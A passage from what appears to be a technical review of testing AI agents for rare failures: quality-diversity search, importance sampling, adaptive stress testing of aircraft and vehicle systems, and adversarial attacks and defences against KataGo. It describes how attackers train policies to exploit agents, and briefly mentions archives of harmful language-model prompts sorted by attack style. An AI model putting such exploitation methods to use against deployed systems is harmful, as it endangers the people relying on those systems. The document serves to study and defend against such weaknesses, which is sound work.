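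A search can also correct for lucky scores while it runs. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) propose using a quarter of all evaluations to retest situations already in the archive, and the rest to test new ones. The algorithm combines all the results for each situation and keeps up to eight situations per cell, so another can replace the top one if its score falls. On standard test problems, this method matched or beat the best earlier method for each problem. The same change improved an established algorithm on three simulated robots without increasing the number of evaluations.

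### Whether the situations would occur in a real game

MADRID can place the players anywhere on the pitch, including in arrangements that no real game would produce. A high-regret situation therefore proves only that TiZero plays badly from that position, and it gives no lower bound on exploitability, because the position may never arise in play. The adversaries that beat KataGo started from an empty board, so their wins prove that an opponent can bring about the losing positions. TiZero's network also has a memory, which holds no earlier play when a situation starts from scratch, so TiZero might do better if it had reached the same position during a match.

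A tester could look for similar positions in recordings of full matches, or train an opponent to steer the game towards them. Even a reachable situation may be too rare to matter in normal use. Some failures need little such checking. For example, an attacker can slow down almost anywhere, so TiZero's trouble with slow attackers probably does not depend on a strange arrangement of players.

### What the reference policies and the grid can miss

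MADRID can detect a mistake only if some reference policy avoids it. If TiZero and all 51 reference policies defend corners equally badly, the estimated regret is zero. This is a serious limitation because 48 of the 51 came from TiZero's own training run and may share its habits. The built-in bots, which have a different origin, were useful references because they shot promptly and passed to well-placed teammates. Agents from other training runs would strengthen the comparison further, even if they were no better than TiZero overall.

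The choice of features also limits what the search can find. If two unrelated mistakes happen with the ball in the same place, they fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the one with the higher regret. One mistake can also fill many cells. The archive's 8,160 cells yielded 11 described kinds of failure, so the number of filled cells is a poor measure of the number of separate weaknesses.

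Other researchers disagree about how diverse a set of failures quality-diversity search finds. Mazouni and colleagues found more diverse faults with it than with a leading method designed for testing policies. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that quality-diversity search found many failures but with low diversity, because after finding one failure, the search concentrated on mutating that failure.

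The two comparisons measured different things. The 2026 paper had each method generate 10,000 test cases and measured how evenly they were spread over the possible inputs. Random testing, which naturally does well on that measure, came second. Mazouni and colleagues looked at how differently the agent behaved when it failed. Evenly spread inputs can all trigger the same mistake, and even two nearly identical inputs can trigger different ones. The warning about repeated mutation is still useful, since a search that keeps returning to one failure may use up its budget before it finds others.

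### Searching over opponents as well

MADRID's search varies the situation but always uses TiZero as the opposing team. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a doctoral thesis posted online in 2025, repeats the MADRID experiment with the same results and again reports no retest. It also uses a small example to show why keeping the opponent fixed can miss the worst case. The example has three opponents and four environments, such as different maps. The third environment has the highest regret averaged over opponents, at 0.4, and the third opponent has the highest regret averaged over environments, at 0.35. That pair has a regret of 0.4, but the first opponent in the first environment has a regret of 0.6, and a search that picks the environment and the opponent separately never tries that combination.

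The thesis uses this idea in MAESTRO, a training method that selects environments and opponents together. It also applies MADRID's approach to language models, using an archive that sorts harmful prompts by type of risk and style of attack.

Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, go further and evolve the strategies of both sides. They point out that methods such as MADRID explore only one side of a contest and hold the other fixed. Their algorithm, called GAME, works in generations:

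1. It starts with 50 random strategies for one side and holds them fixed.
2. It searches for varied strategies that do well against them on the other side, keeping up to 20 for each fixed opponent, or 1,000 in total.
3. It selects 50 of these 1,000 as the fixed opponents for the next generation.
4. The sides swap roles, and the process repeats for ten generations.

The experiment compared four ways to make the selection in step 3. "Random" picks any 50 strategies. "Behavior", the original method, uses an image-recognition network to compare pictures of the games and picks strategies whose games look different. The two new methods first play all 1,000 strategies against the 50 previous opponents. "Ranking" then groups strategies by which opponents they do best and worst against, and picks the one with the best average from each group. "Pareto" treats each opponent as a separate objective and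 favours strategies that no other strategy outperforms on every objective.

Anne and colleagues ran each method 20 times on three simple games: Pong, a chase between a cat and a mouse, and a chase with two pursuers and two evaders. Every run had 1.5 million evaluations, including those that the new methods spent on their extra matches. The final strategies from all the runs then played each other in a new tournament. These are the median results for the cat, which is faster than the mouse but turns more slowly:

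| Measure | Ranking | Pareto | Behavior | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the best cat | 56.7% | 52.6% | 42.0% | 39.5% |
| Best cat's score against its worst opponent | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Score of the best-suited cat against the hardest mouse | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Mice needed to beat every cat in the set | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A score above 0.5 means the cat caught the mouse. The second row is below 0.5 for all four methods, so even the most robust cat typically lost to some mouse. In the third row, the collection chosen by Ranking usually contained a cat that could catch any given mouse. The third and last rows show that a single mouse could typically beat every cat in the collections chosen by Behavior and Random.

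Ranking generally did best in the other games too, although in Pong the hardest opponents could always force at least a tie. Behavior did no better than Random overall. Strategies whose games look different may therefore have the same weakness, a reason for caution about any archive that sorts failures by appearance or position. Comparing results against many opponents better showed whether two strategies really differed.

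GAME has no fixed victim, so it does not replace a search like MADRID for the mistakes of one particular agent. A tester could use its final collection of strategies as a varied pool of opponents, then train further opponents against the agent under test. It is also unclear how well the method would work in a game as complex as football. The strategies were very small neural networks, and in all three games, at most three counter-strategies were enough to defeat every member of a typical collection.

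## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search like MADRID finds situations in which an agent does badly, but does not measure how often they come up in use. The simplest way to estimate that is to sample situations at random, in the proportions in which they arise in use, and count the failures.

### What a run without failures proves

If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. Since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, the bound is

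$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. An agent with a 0.3% failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs in $n$ trials, the upper bound on the rate rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the same claim takes 4.7 million trials.

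Measuring a failure rate takes even more trials than bounding it. With $k$ observed failures, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so an error of 10% requires 100 failures. If the agent fails once in a million trials, observing that many failures takes about 100 million trials.

The trials must also be independent. Replaying 100 driving logs ten times each gives fewer than 1,000 independent trials, and only 100 if the planner and simulator have no randomness.

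### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by testing more often where failure is likely, then correcting for the extra attention. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that situation $x$ arises in use and $Q(x)$ the probability that the tester samples it. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the agent fails in trial $i$ and 0 if it does not. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i.$$

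The estimate weights each trial by $P/Q$, where $P$ is the probability that the situation arises in use and $Q$ is the probability that the tester samples it. If the tester samples a situation 500 times more often than it arises in use, a failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as $Q$ is above zero for every situation that can arise in use and lead to a failure.

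Suppose a self-driving car encounters icy roads in 0.1% of its drives and crashes in 1% of those, but never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 drives. A tester runs 10,000 simulated drives, half of them on icy roads and half drawn from the natural distribution. An icy drive is about 500 times as common in the test as in use, so its weight is about 0.002. The test has about 50 crashes, and the estimate is

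$$\frac{50\times0.002}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need about 5 million drives for the same precision, or 500 times as many.

### How a precise estimate can be far too low

The saving depends on knowing where the car fails. Suppose it also crashes in 3% of drives through roadworks at night, which make up another 0.1% of natural driving. The true crash rate is then 4 in 100,000. The natural half of the test contains only about five drives through night roadworks, so there is an 86% chance that none of them ends in a crash. If none does, the tester reports a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 14%, although the true rate is four times as high.

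In most of the remaining cases, the test produces one roadworks crash. Its weight is 2, which raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000, about five times too high. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but the tester runs the test only once.

A more cautious tester would bound the rate of other failures separately. If the 5,000 natural drives contain no crashes away from ice, the $3/n$ rule can only bound the rate of such crashes at 60 in 100,000. The much lower estimate therefore depends on the assumption that ice is the car's only weakness.

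Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, proved that this kind of underestimate can have a small apparent error. In their example, a disturbance follows the standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the disturbance is too large in either direction. The tester knows about only one direction and centres the sampling there.

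With failure thresholds at 4 and −3.6, for instance, the true failure rate is about 19 in 100,000. A tester who samples around 4 would find a failure on the negative side less than once in $10^{13}$ trials. After 10,000 trials, the estimate would be about 3 in 100,000, with an apparent standard error of 2%. Running more trials would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would stay at about 3 in 100,000.

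Methods that learn the sampling distribution can have the same problem. The cross-entropy method, a common choice, samples situations, shifts its distribution towards those closest to failure, and repeats. If the early rounds find only one type of failure, later rounds may concentrate on it. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions.

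A common safeguard, called a defensive mixture, is to keep drawing some trials from the natural distribution, as in the driving example. If half the trials are natural, no weight can exceed 2, so one unexpected failure cannot completely overwhelm the estimate. But a small test can still miss some types of failure, as in the roadworks example. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) handle these two problems separately in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. Their method first looks for the failure regions, then fits a sampling distribution whose estimates have finite variance. They caution that finite variance does not guarantee a stable result with a fixed number of trials.

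Arief and colleagues instead aim for an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, and possibly some situations the agent handles, then estimate the probability of that region. The bound is guaranteed only if an agent that fails in one situation also fails in every more extreme one. This is plausible for some physical disturbances, but a neural network policy may fail in one situation and cope with a more extreme one.

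### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

To choose a good sampling distribution, the tester needs to predict where the agent fails, which is difficult when there are almost no failures to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this by using records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a network to predict failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They then used its predictions to choose tests for the finished agent.

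The experiments used two tasks. In the first, an agent drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the second, a simulated humanoid robot started in a random standing pose and failed if it fell over.

To search for a failure, the method drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. The table also gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability:

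| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, guided testing | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. Using the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once. The predictor reduced computing time by a factor of 27 for driving and 61 for the humanoid, including the time to train it.

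The savings in estimating the rate were much smaller, at 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate has to cover every type of failure that contributes substantially to the total, whereas a search can stop at the first failure. The method therefore draws a situation from the natural distribution and accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. A predicted risk of 4% gives a 20% chance of acceptance, and a risk of 0.01% gives 1%. Uesato and colleagues proved that using the square root minimises the estimate's variance if the predictions are correct and the agent can either succeed or fail from the same start.

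The predictions only need to rank situations by risk roughly correctly. If they are all ten times too high, the correction cancels the error. A roughly correct ranking requires the weaker versions to fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If late training introduces a new weakness, the predictor may assign a low risk to situations that expose it, and the estimate will usually be too low. The tester must also be able to set the starting situation and sample easily from the natural distribution.

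As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided method and using the random-testing estimate if random testing finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

The method can also help a developer choose which version to deploy. One experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them by the end of the evaluation, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

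### Searching for the most likely path to failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that makes a system fail, but it does not estimate the failure rate. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend.

A reinforcement learning agent controls the disturbances, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. If $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is the likelihood of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, the agent tries to maximise

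$$\prod_t p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

over sequences that end in failure. At each step its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, so adding up the rewards is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods. At the end it receives a bonus for a failure or, if there was none, a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft. The likelihood term matters because an unrestricted search could always make one aircraft swerve into another at the last moment.

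The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In several of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three ended up with the same vertical instruction. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

The 18% is the success rate of the search, not the failure rate of ACAS X. In ordinary simulation of nearly 6 million encounters, a later version of the system had a near-collision rate of about 0.017%. The likelihood of the worst path is not a failure rate either. Suppose one type of failure can occur along only one path, with a probability of 1 in a million, and another can occur along 10,000 paths, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. The search would rank the first type higher, although the second is 100 times as common.

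As with trained opponents, an unsuccessful search does not show that no failure exists. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that the likelihood reward can itself cause the search to miss a failure, because the agent running the search may learn to take only likely actions. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for hard exploration problems, to find failures in a pedestrian-crossing scenario without a distance penalty to guide the search.

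*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found likelier failures with deep reinforcement learning than with tree search. In 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the test added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared adaptive stress testing with a diffusion sampler, which learns to generate varied error sequences that bring the vehicles close together:

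| Method | Episodes | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion sampler | 300 | 3.1% |

By the $3/n$ rule, the random tests show only that the collision rate is below 0.15% under the assumed sensor errors. Adaptive stress testing caused far more collisions than the diffusion sampler, but the sensor errors it used were much less likely, and it tended to settle on a single pattern. It was also sensitive to its settings. In the tuning runs, changing the learning rate alone moved the share of collisions between 3% and 96%.

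The diffusion sampler's nine collisions were more varied and more plausible. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, so Warner and colleagues attributed only the other five to the planner.

Diffusion samplers can miss failure types too. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), collisions with cars from the north were so common in the training data for a four-way junction that the model missed collisions with cars from other directions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) proposes measuring the share of samples that fail separately from coverage, which is how much of the full range of failures the sampler reproduces. Measuring coverage requires a reference set of failures, which is hard to obtain for a very reliable system.

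### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

Feng, Sun and colleagues combined learned adversarial traffic with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), so their tests could estimate crash rates as well as produce crashes. The surrounding cars normally follow a model of human driving built from recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre.

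The weight of a test drive is the product of the ratios at each step. If human drivers cut in at a given moment with probability 0.0001 and the test raises this to 0.1, the manoeuvre contributes a factor of 0.001. Two such manoeuvres together contribute a factor of 0.000001.

Training the network was difficult because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. The team discarded moments with no prospect of a crash, which made up 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment, and joined the rest together. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on the same problem.

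On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about 1 of every 6 million 400-metre drives in natural traffic and 1 of every 310 in the adversarial traffic. After weighting, the adversarial rate agreed with the natural one. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The same adversarial traffic, without retraining, also tested a second driving program about 1,000 times faster than natural traffic did.

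The team then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. The estimate reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. This speed-up of about 100,000-fold is the largest the paper reports.

A high crash count does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the crash rate. In one variant, the policy being trained also collected the training data. The raw number of crashes rose during training, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. The team avoided this by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy.

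The comparison with natural traffic is strong evidence for the overall crash rate, but weaker evidence for the rates of uncommon types of crash. The team simulated 234 million natural drives, which would contain about 37 crashes at the measured rate. A type that accounts for 1% of crashes would probably not appear among them. The tests also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not factors such as weather, so the estimated rates do not cover every crash the car might have on a real road.

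### Rare failures of robots and language models

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to walking robots and robot arms by training a failure predictor. The predictor learns from the current policy's own attempts and updates as the policy changes, whereas Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on weaker versions of the agent. The team uses the predictor's output only to rank situations by risk, and mixes in uniform sampling so that every candidate situation can be selected. The main purpose is to collect useful training data, but the recorded selection probabilities also allow a weighted estimate of the failure rate.

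*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studies language models that answer almost every question in a benchmark correctly. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one error in 100,000. Confirming that by the $3/n$ rule would take about 300,000 error-free trials. The paper found that errors were concentrated in certain kinds of question, so it sampled those more often, using the cross-entropy method with a defensive mixture.

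Some failures depend more on the agent's random choices than on the situation. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study language models that occasionally produce a harmful sequence of outputs by chance. They alter the model's weights to make the event more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the difference in probability between the two models. They change the weights because changing the starting situation would not isolate this risk. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They could check their results against independent estimates of all the true probabilities, which testers usually lack when measuring a new failure.

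*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) aims for a high-confidence bound instead of a single estimate. It uses a statistical model to find the starting states most likely to lead to failure, samples them more often, and uses a defensive mixture to keep the weights bounded. Such a bound is easier to defend than an estimate whose apparent error depends on having found every failure type.

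### Natural frequency and deliberate attack

A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution of situations. If a car crashes in 1% of icy drives, its overall rate of ice-related crashes is 1 in 100,000 drives where 0.1% of drives are icy, and 1 in 2,000 where 5% are. If testers report the failure rate for each type of situation, others can recalculate the total for their own conditions.

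How often a failure occurs in ordinary use is a poor guide to risk when someone can choose the situation. The humanoid robot fell once in 110,000 random episodes but once in 33 when a program picked the starting pose. Anyone who found a pose that reliably made it fall could use that pose again. The rings that KataGo misjudges are rare in ordinary games, but an opponent who knows the cyclic attack can create one in almost every game.

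A simple formula shows how quickly deliberate attacks can dominate. If a failure occurs naturally with probability $p$, an attacker causes it with probability $q$, and attackers account for a fraction $a$ of all uses, the overall failure rate is

$$(1-a)\,p+a\,q.$$

Suppose a failure has a natural rate $p$ of one in a million, and an attacker can cause it with probability $q = 0.9$. If the fraction $a$ of users who are attackers is one in 10,000, the overall rate is about 91 in a million, and attackers cause nearly all the failures. Importance sampling can estimate $p$, and training an opponent against the agent gives a lower bound on the highest $q$ an attacker could achieve. Neither test can estimate $a$, which depends on what people stand to gain from the failure and can rise sharply once the method of causing it becomes public.

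## Repairing the agent and testing it again

Developers usually repair an agent by training it further on the situations where it fails. They then play the old attacker against the repaired agent, and the attacker usually loses, but this shows only that the repair blocked that attack. For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent that always plays rock can learn to beat paper by always playing scissors, but it will then lose every game to rock. To find out whether a repaired agent is harder to beat, the tester has to freeze it and train new opponents against it.

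Gleave and colleagues ran into this problem with their simulated robots. They trained a victim further against the opponent that had made it fall over. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that the repaired victim resisted that opponent but lost to a new one trained against it in the same way. The victim also did worse than before against ordinary opponents. Guo and colleagues tried the same repair in 2021 and found that it could protect against weaker attackers, but they did not train an attacker against the repaired agent.

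### Three meanings of robustness

The most thorough retest of repaired agents is by Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, presented at AAAI in 2025. They tested three defences against the cyclic attack, in which the attacker captures a large ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly, so they defined robustness in three other ways.

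A program is human-robust if it does not make losing mistakes that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. In the definition, a hypothetical all-knowing observer chooses moments for a person to take over from the program. The program is not human-robust if the person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result without hindsight. The observer chooses the moments because a person who had to choose them would need to predict the program's blunders. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits, such as when beginners waste moves on capturing stones that are already lost and happen to remove stones an attacker could use later.

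Training-compute robustness is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games against the victim while using no more computation per move than the victim does. Experiments can only put an upper limit on it, because an attack that needs less training computation may exist. The computation used to train the victim is already an upper limit for a win rate of one half, since a copy of the victim would win half its games against it. Anyone who has the victim's weights could make that copy without any training, so the measure is useful only when the weights are secret, as they were in these experiments.

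Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more. As a baseline, the team had the victim play a copy of itself, increasing the victim's visits while keeping the copy's fixed. If the victim needs much more search to beat an attacker than to beat the copy, search is not an efficient way to correct the weakness.

### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other kinds of rings. Within two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many such positions, according to a comment on *Go has been un-solved*.

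The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. However, Tseng and colleagues report that training this attacker further raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, with only a slight change in strategy. They do not give the number of visits for the 92%. Their detailed results, which include an earlier test by Wang and colleagues on the May 2023 network, show how much it matters:

| KataGo network | Type of attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute, as a share of KataGo's |
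|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The December 2023 network plays better than any human with only about 64 visits, so all these tests were against a program whose average play is superhuman.

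In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo plays a move that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position. As a result, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. Giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule makes illegal.

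The attacker used 600 visits in these tests, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but it did not win just by searching more. Even without search, the gift attacker and two others that the team tested against KataGo at 512 visits won 13% to 29% of their games. The gift attack does fail quickly when KataGo searches more than about 1,000 visits.

This weakness appears to predate the repair, because Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. The gift attacker did less well against those networks, probably because it was specialised in leading the December 2023 network into these positions. To tell whether a repair has caused a new weakness, a tester should therefore compare how the old and new versions evaluate the losing positions, as well as how often each version loses.

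In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attacker and the latest cyclic attacker to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker had lost all 200 of its test games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits by making KataGo form a larger, oblong ring. Retesting with only the two earlier attackers would not have revealed this weakness.

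This attacker also beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the attacker trained against that network. The earlier test had therefore underestimated the network's weakness.

KataGo's network seems to learn how to handle particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that covers the rest. It can learn to handle the kinds it trains on, so a lack of capacity for such rings does not explain the original failure. A complete lack of examples cannot be the whole cause either, since the May 2024 network had trained on cyclic positions for well over a year.

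### Nine rounds of attack and defence

To test whether KataGo had too little practice against the attack, Tseng and colleagues took the 2022 version that the original cyclic attacker had beaten and trained it much more heavily. This defender played 18% of its training games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill. When its results against the attacker levelled off, the team froze the defender and trained the attacker further against it. They repeated this for nine rounds, and the defender never trained against the last attacker.

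Defenders usually learned to beat the attacker they had trained against and all the earlier ones. With 256 visits, they quickly reached win rates above 95%, but rarely 100%. However, the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Training that attacker, including the earlier attackers it was developed from, took 26% as much computation as training the defender. But the defender's total also includes training all the attackers it had practised against. Without them, the figure rises to about 33%.

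The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly when the defender had at least 16 visits. A developer who stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that the defence had succeeded. But the ninth attacker also beat every earlier defender, even when they used 4,096 visits, so the weaker attackers probably got stuck in training.

An outsider would not normally have access to all the intermediate defenders, so the team trained two more attackers against only the final version. One used 5% as much computation as the defender and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The other used 9% and won 91%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5% of games, so extra search protected the defender well against these two.

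All of these attackers captured rings, although the rings differed in size and the shape of the attacker's group inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player. An amateur can stop most of these attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is in danger. The program therefore fails the test of human robustness even when the attacker needs a lot of computation to beat it.

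This experiment makes it unlikely that the first defence failed only because KataGo saw too few attack games or because the positions were handwritten. Nine rounds may still have given the defender too little variety. Rings can differ in size, in the surrounding groups and in how many moves each side needs to make a capture, so nine attackers cover only a small part of the possibilities.

The repair also made the program weaker in ordinary play, though it was still far stronger than any human. The final defender lost 66% of its games against the unrepaired version when both used 4,096 visits. Retesting it only against attackers would not have revealed this loss.

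### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, to test Wu's explanation that convolution makes the program miscount a ring's liberties. Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer version entirely by self-play. At 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professional players.

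After further training, the cyclic attacker won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Before that training, it had already won 2.5% at 512 visits.

The team also built a position by hand on an 11×11 board. Black was winning, but the transformer with 512 visits put White's chance of winning at 79.9%. After a one-stone change that broke the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it evaluated the original position correctly.

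The result rules out convolution as a necessary cause of the weakness. The team also trained a small convolutional network by the same method, and the attacker trained against the transformer beat that network too, so the attack does not depend on some peculiarity of transformers.

Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, and reports that this design significantly reduced the cyclic attack's average success rate from 70%. Tseng and colleagues note that the network was still vulnerable to a set of positions from the original attack. Testing on those positions does not measure how it would do against an attacker trained specifically to beat it.

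The transformer experiment is weak evidence that attacks take little compute. Training the victim took only 563 V100 days, and the additional training for its attacker took 409, or 73% as much. Including the original attacker's training, the attacker took more than four times as much compute to train as the victim.

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that plays only copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in normal games but fails on rings. They argue by elimination, however, because all the networks they attacked had learned mainly by self-play. The cause could also be a more general limitation of deep learning. A direct test would compare similar networks trained by self-play and by a method with more varied opponents.

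### Training against a population

AlphaStar's league used varied opponents on a very large scale, but it was too complicated to show how much the number of opponents mattered. Czempin and Gleave isolated that factor in two small zero-sum games. One was Laser Tag, a two-player shooting game that Lanctot and colleagues had used. In the other, Simple Push, the defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out. The defender does better when it is close to the target and the aggressor is far away.

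The standard attack failed in the original version of Simple Push, so the team let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless signals. An ideal player would ignore the signals, but they gave an attacker another way to confuse the victim. The change made the attack succeed, which supports the earlier suggestion that agents are more vulnerable when an opponent controls more of what they observe.

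In each game, the team trained one main agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They alternated between training the opponents and training the main agent, giving each 25 million steps in total. They then froze the main agent and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps. For each population size, they trained five main agents and three attackers against each. They measured robustness by the number of steps an attacker needed to outperform the main agent.

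In Laser Tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform agents trained by ordinary self-play. They generally needed more steps against agents trained with larger populations of opponents, and nearly twice as many when the population was 80. But training 80 opponents as well as the main agent took 81 times as much computation as self-play, and each increase in population size helped less than the last.

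The comparison also depended on how long the attackers trained. With enough training, they outperformed the population-trained agents on average. Their average performance against self-play agents fell after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end of training. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attacker training was less stable against self-play agents, whose robustness varied widely between seeds. A tester who reports results from only one point in training could rank the two kinds of agent in the wrong order.

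In Simple Push, population training was much more efficient. The team repaired the aggressor, since the defender was already fairly hard to attack. With populations of 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents, attackers needed to train for at least as many steps as the aggressor had. Using more than two opponents had no clear benefit, and using two required only three times as much training as self-play.

Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends more on the number of distinct strategies a game allows than on the number of positions. Simple Push has a handful of strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. Results from two small games cannot establish this, but if it is true, Go would probably need a large population, because even the cyclic attack has many forms.

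### Weighing the two readings

On the optimistic reading, the defences made attacks more expensive and left fewer ways to win. In *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the Go experiments, the researchers say that finding the new attacks took more computation than attacking an undefended KataGo. The figures for cyclic attacks at 4,096 visits support this:

| Target | Attacker's total training, in V100 days | Attacker's win rate |
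|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 2,223 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 3,671 | 75% |
| Final defender after nine rounds | 7,337 | 59% |

There is also some evidence that the attacks became narrower. The cyclic attacker that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair removed other options. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had reproduced the original attack by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the new one against KataGo with 512 visits.

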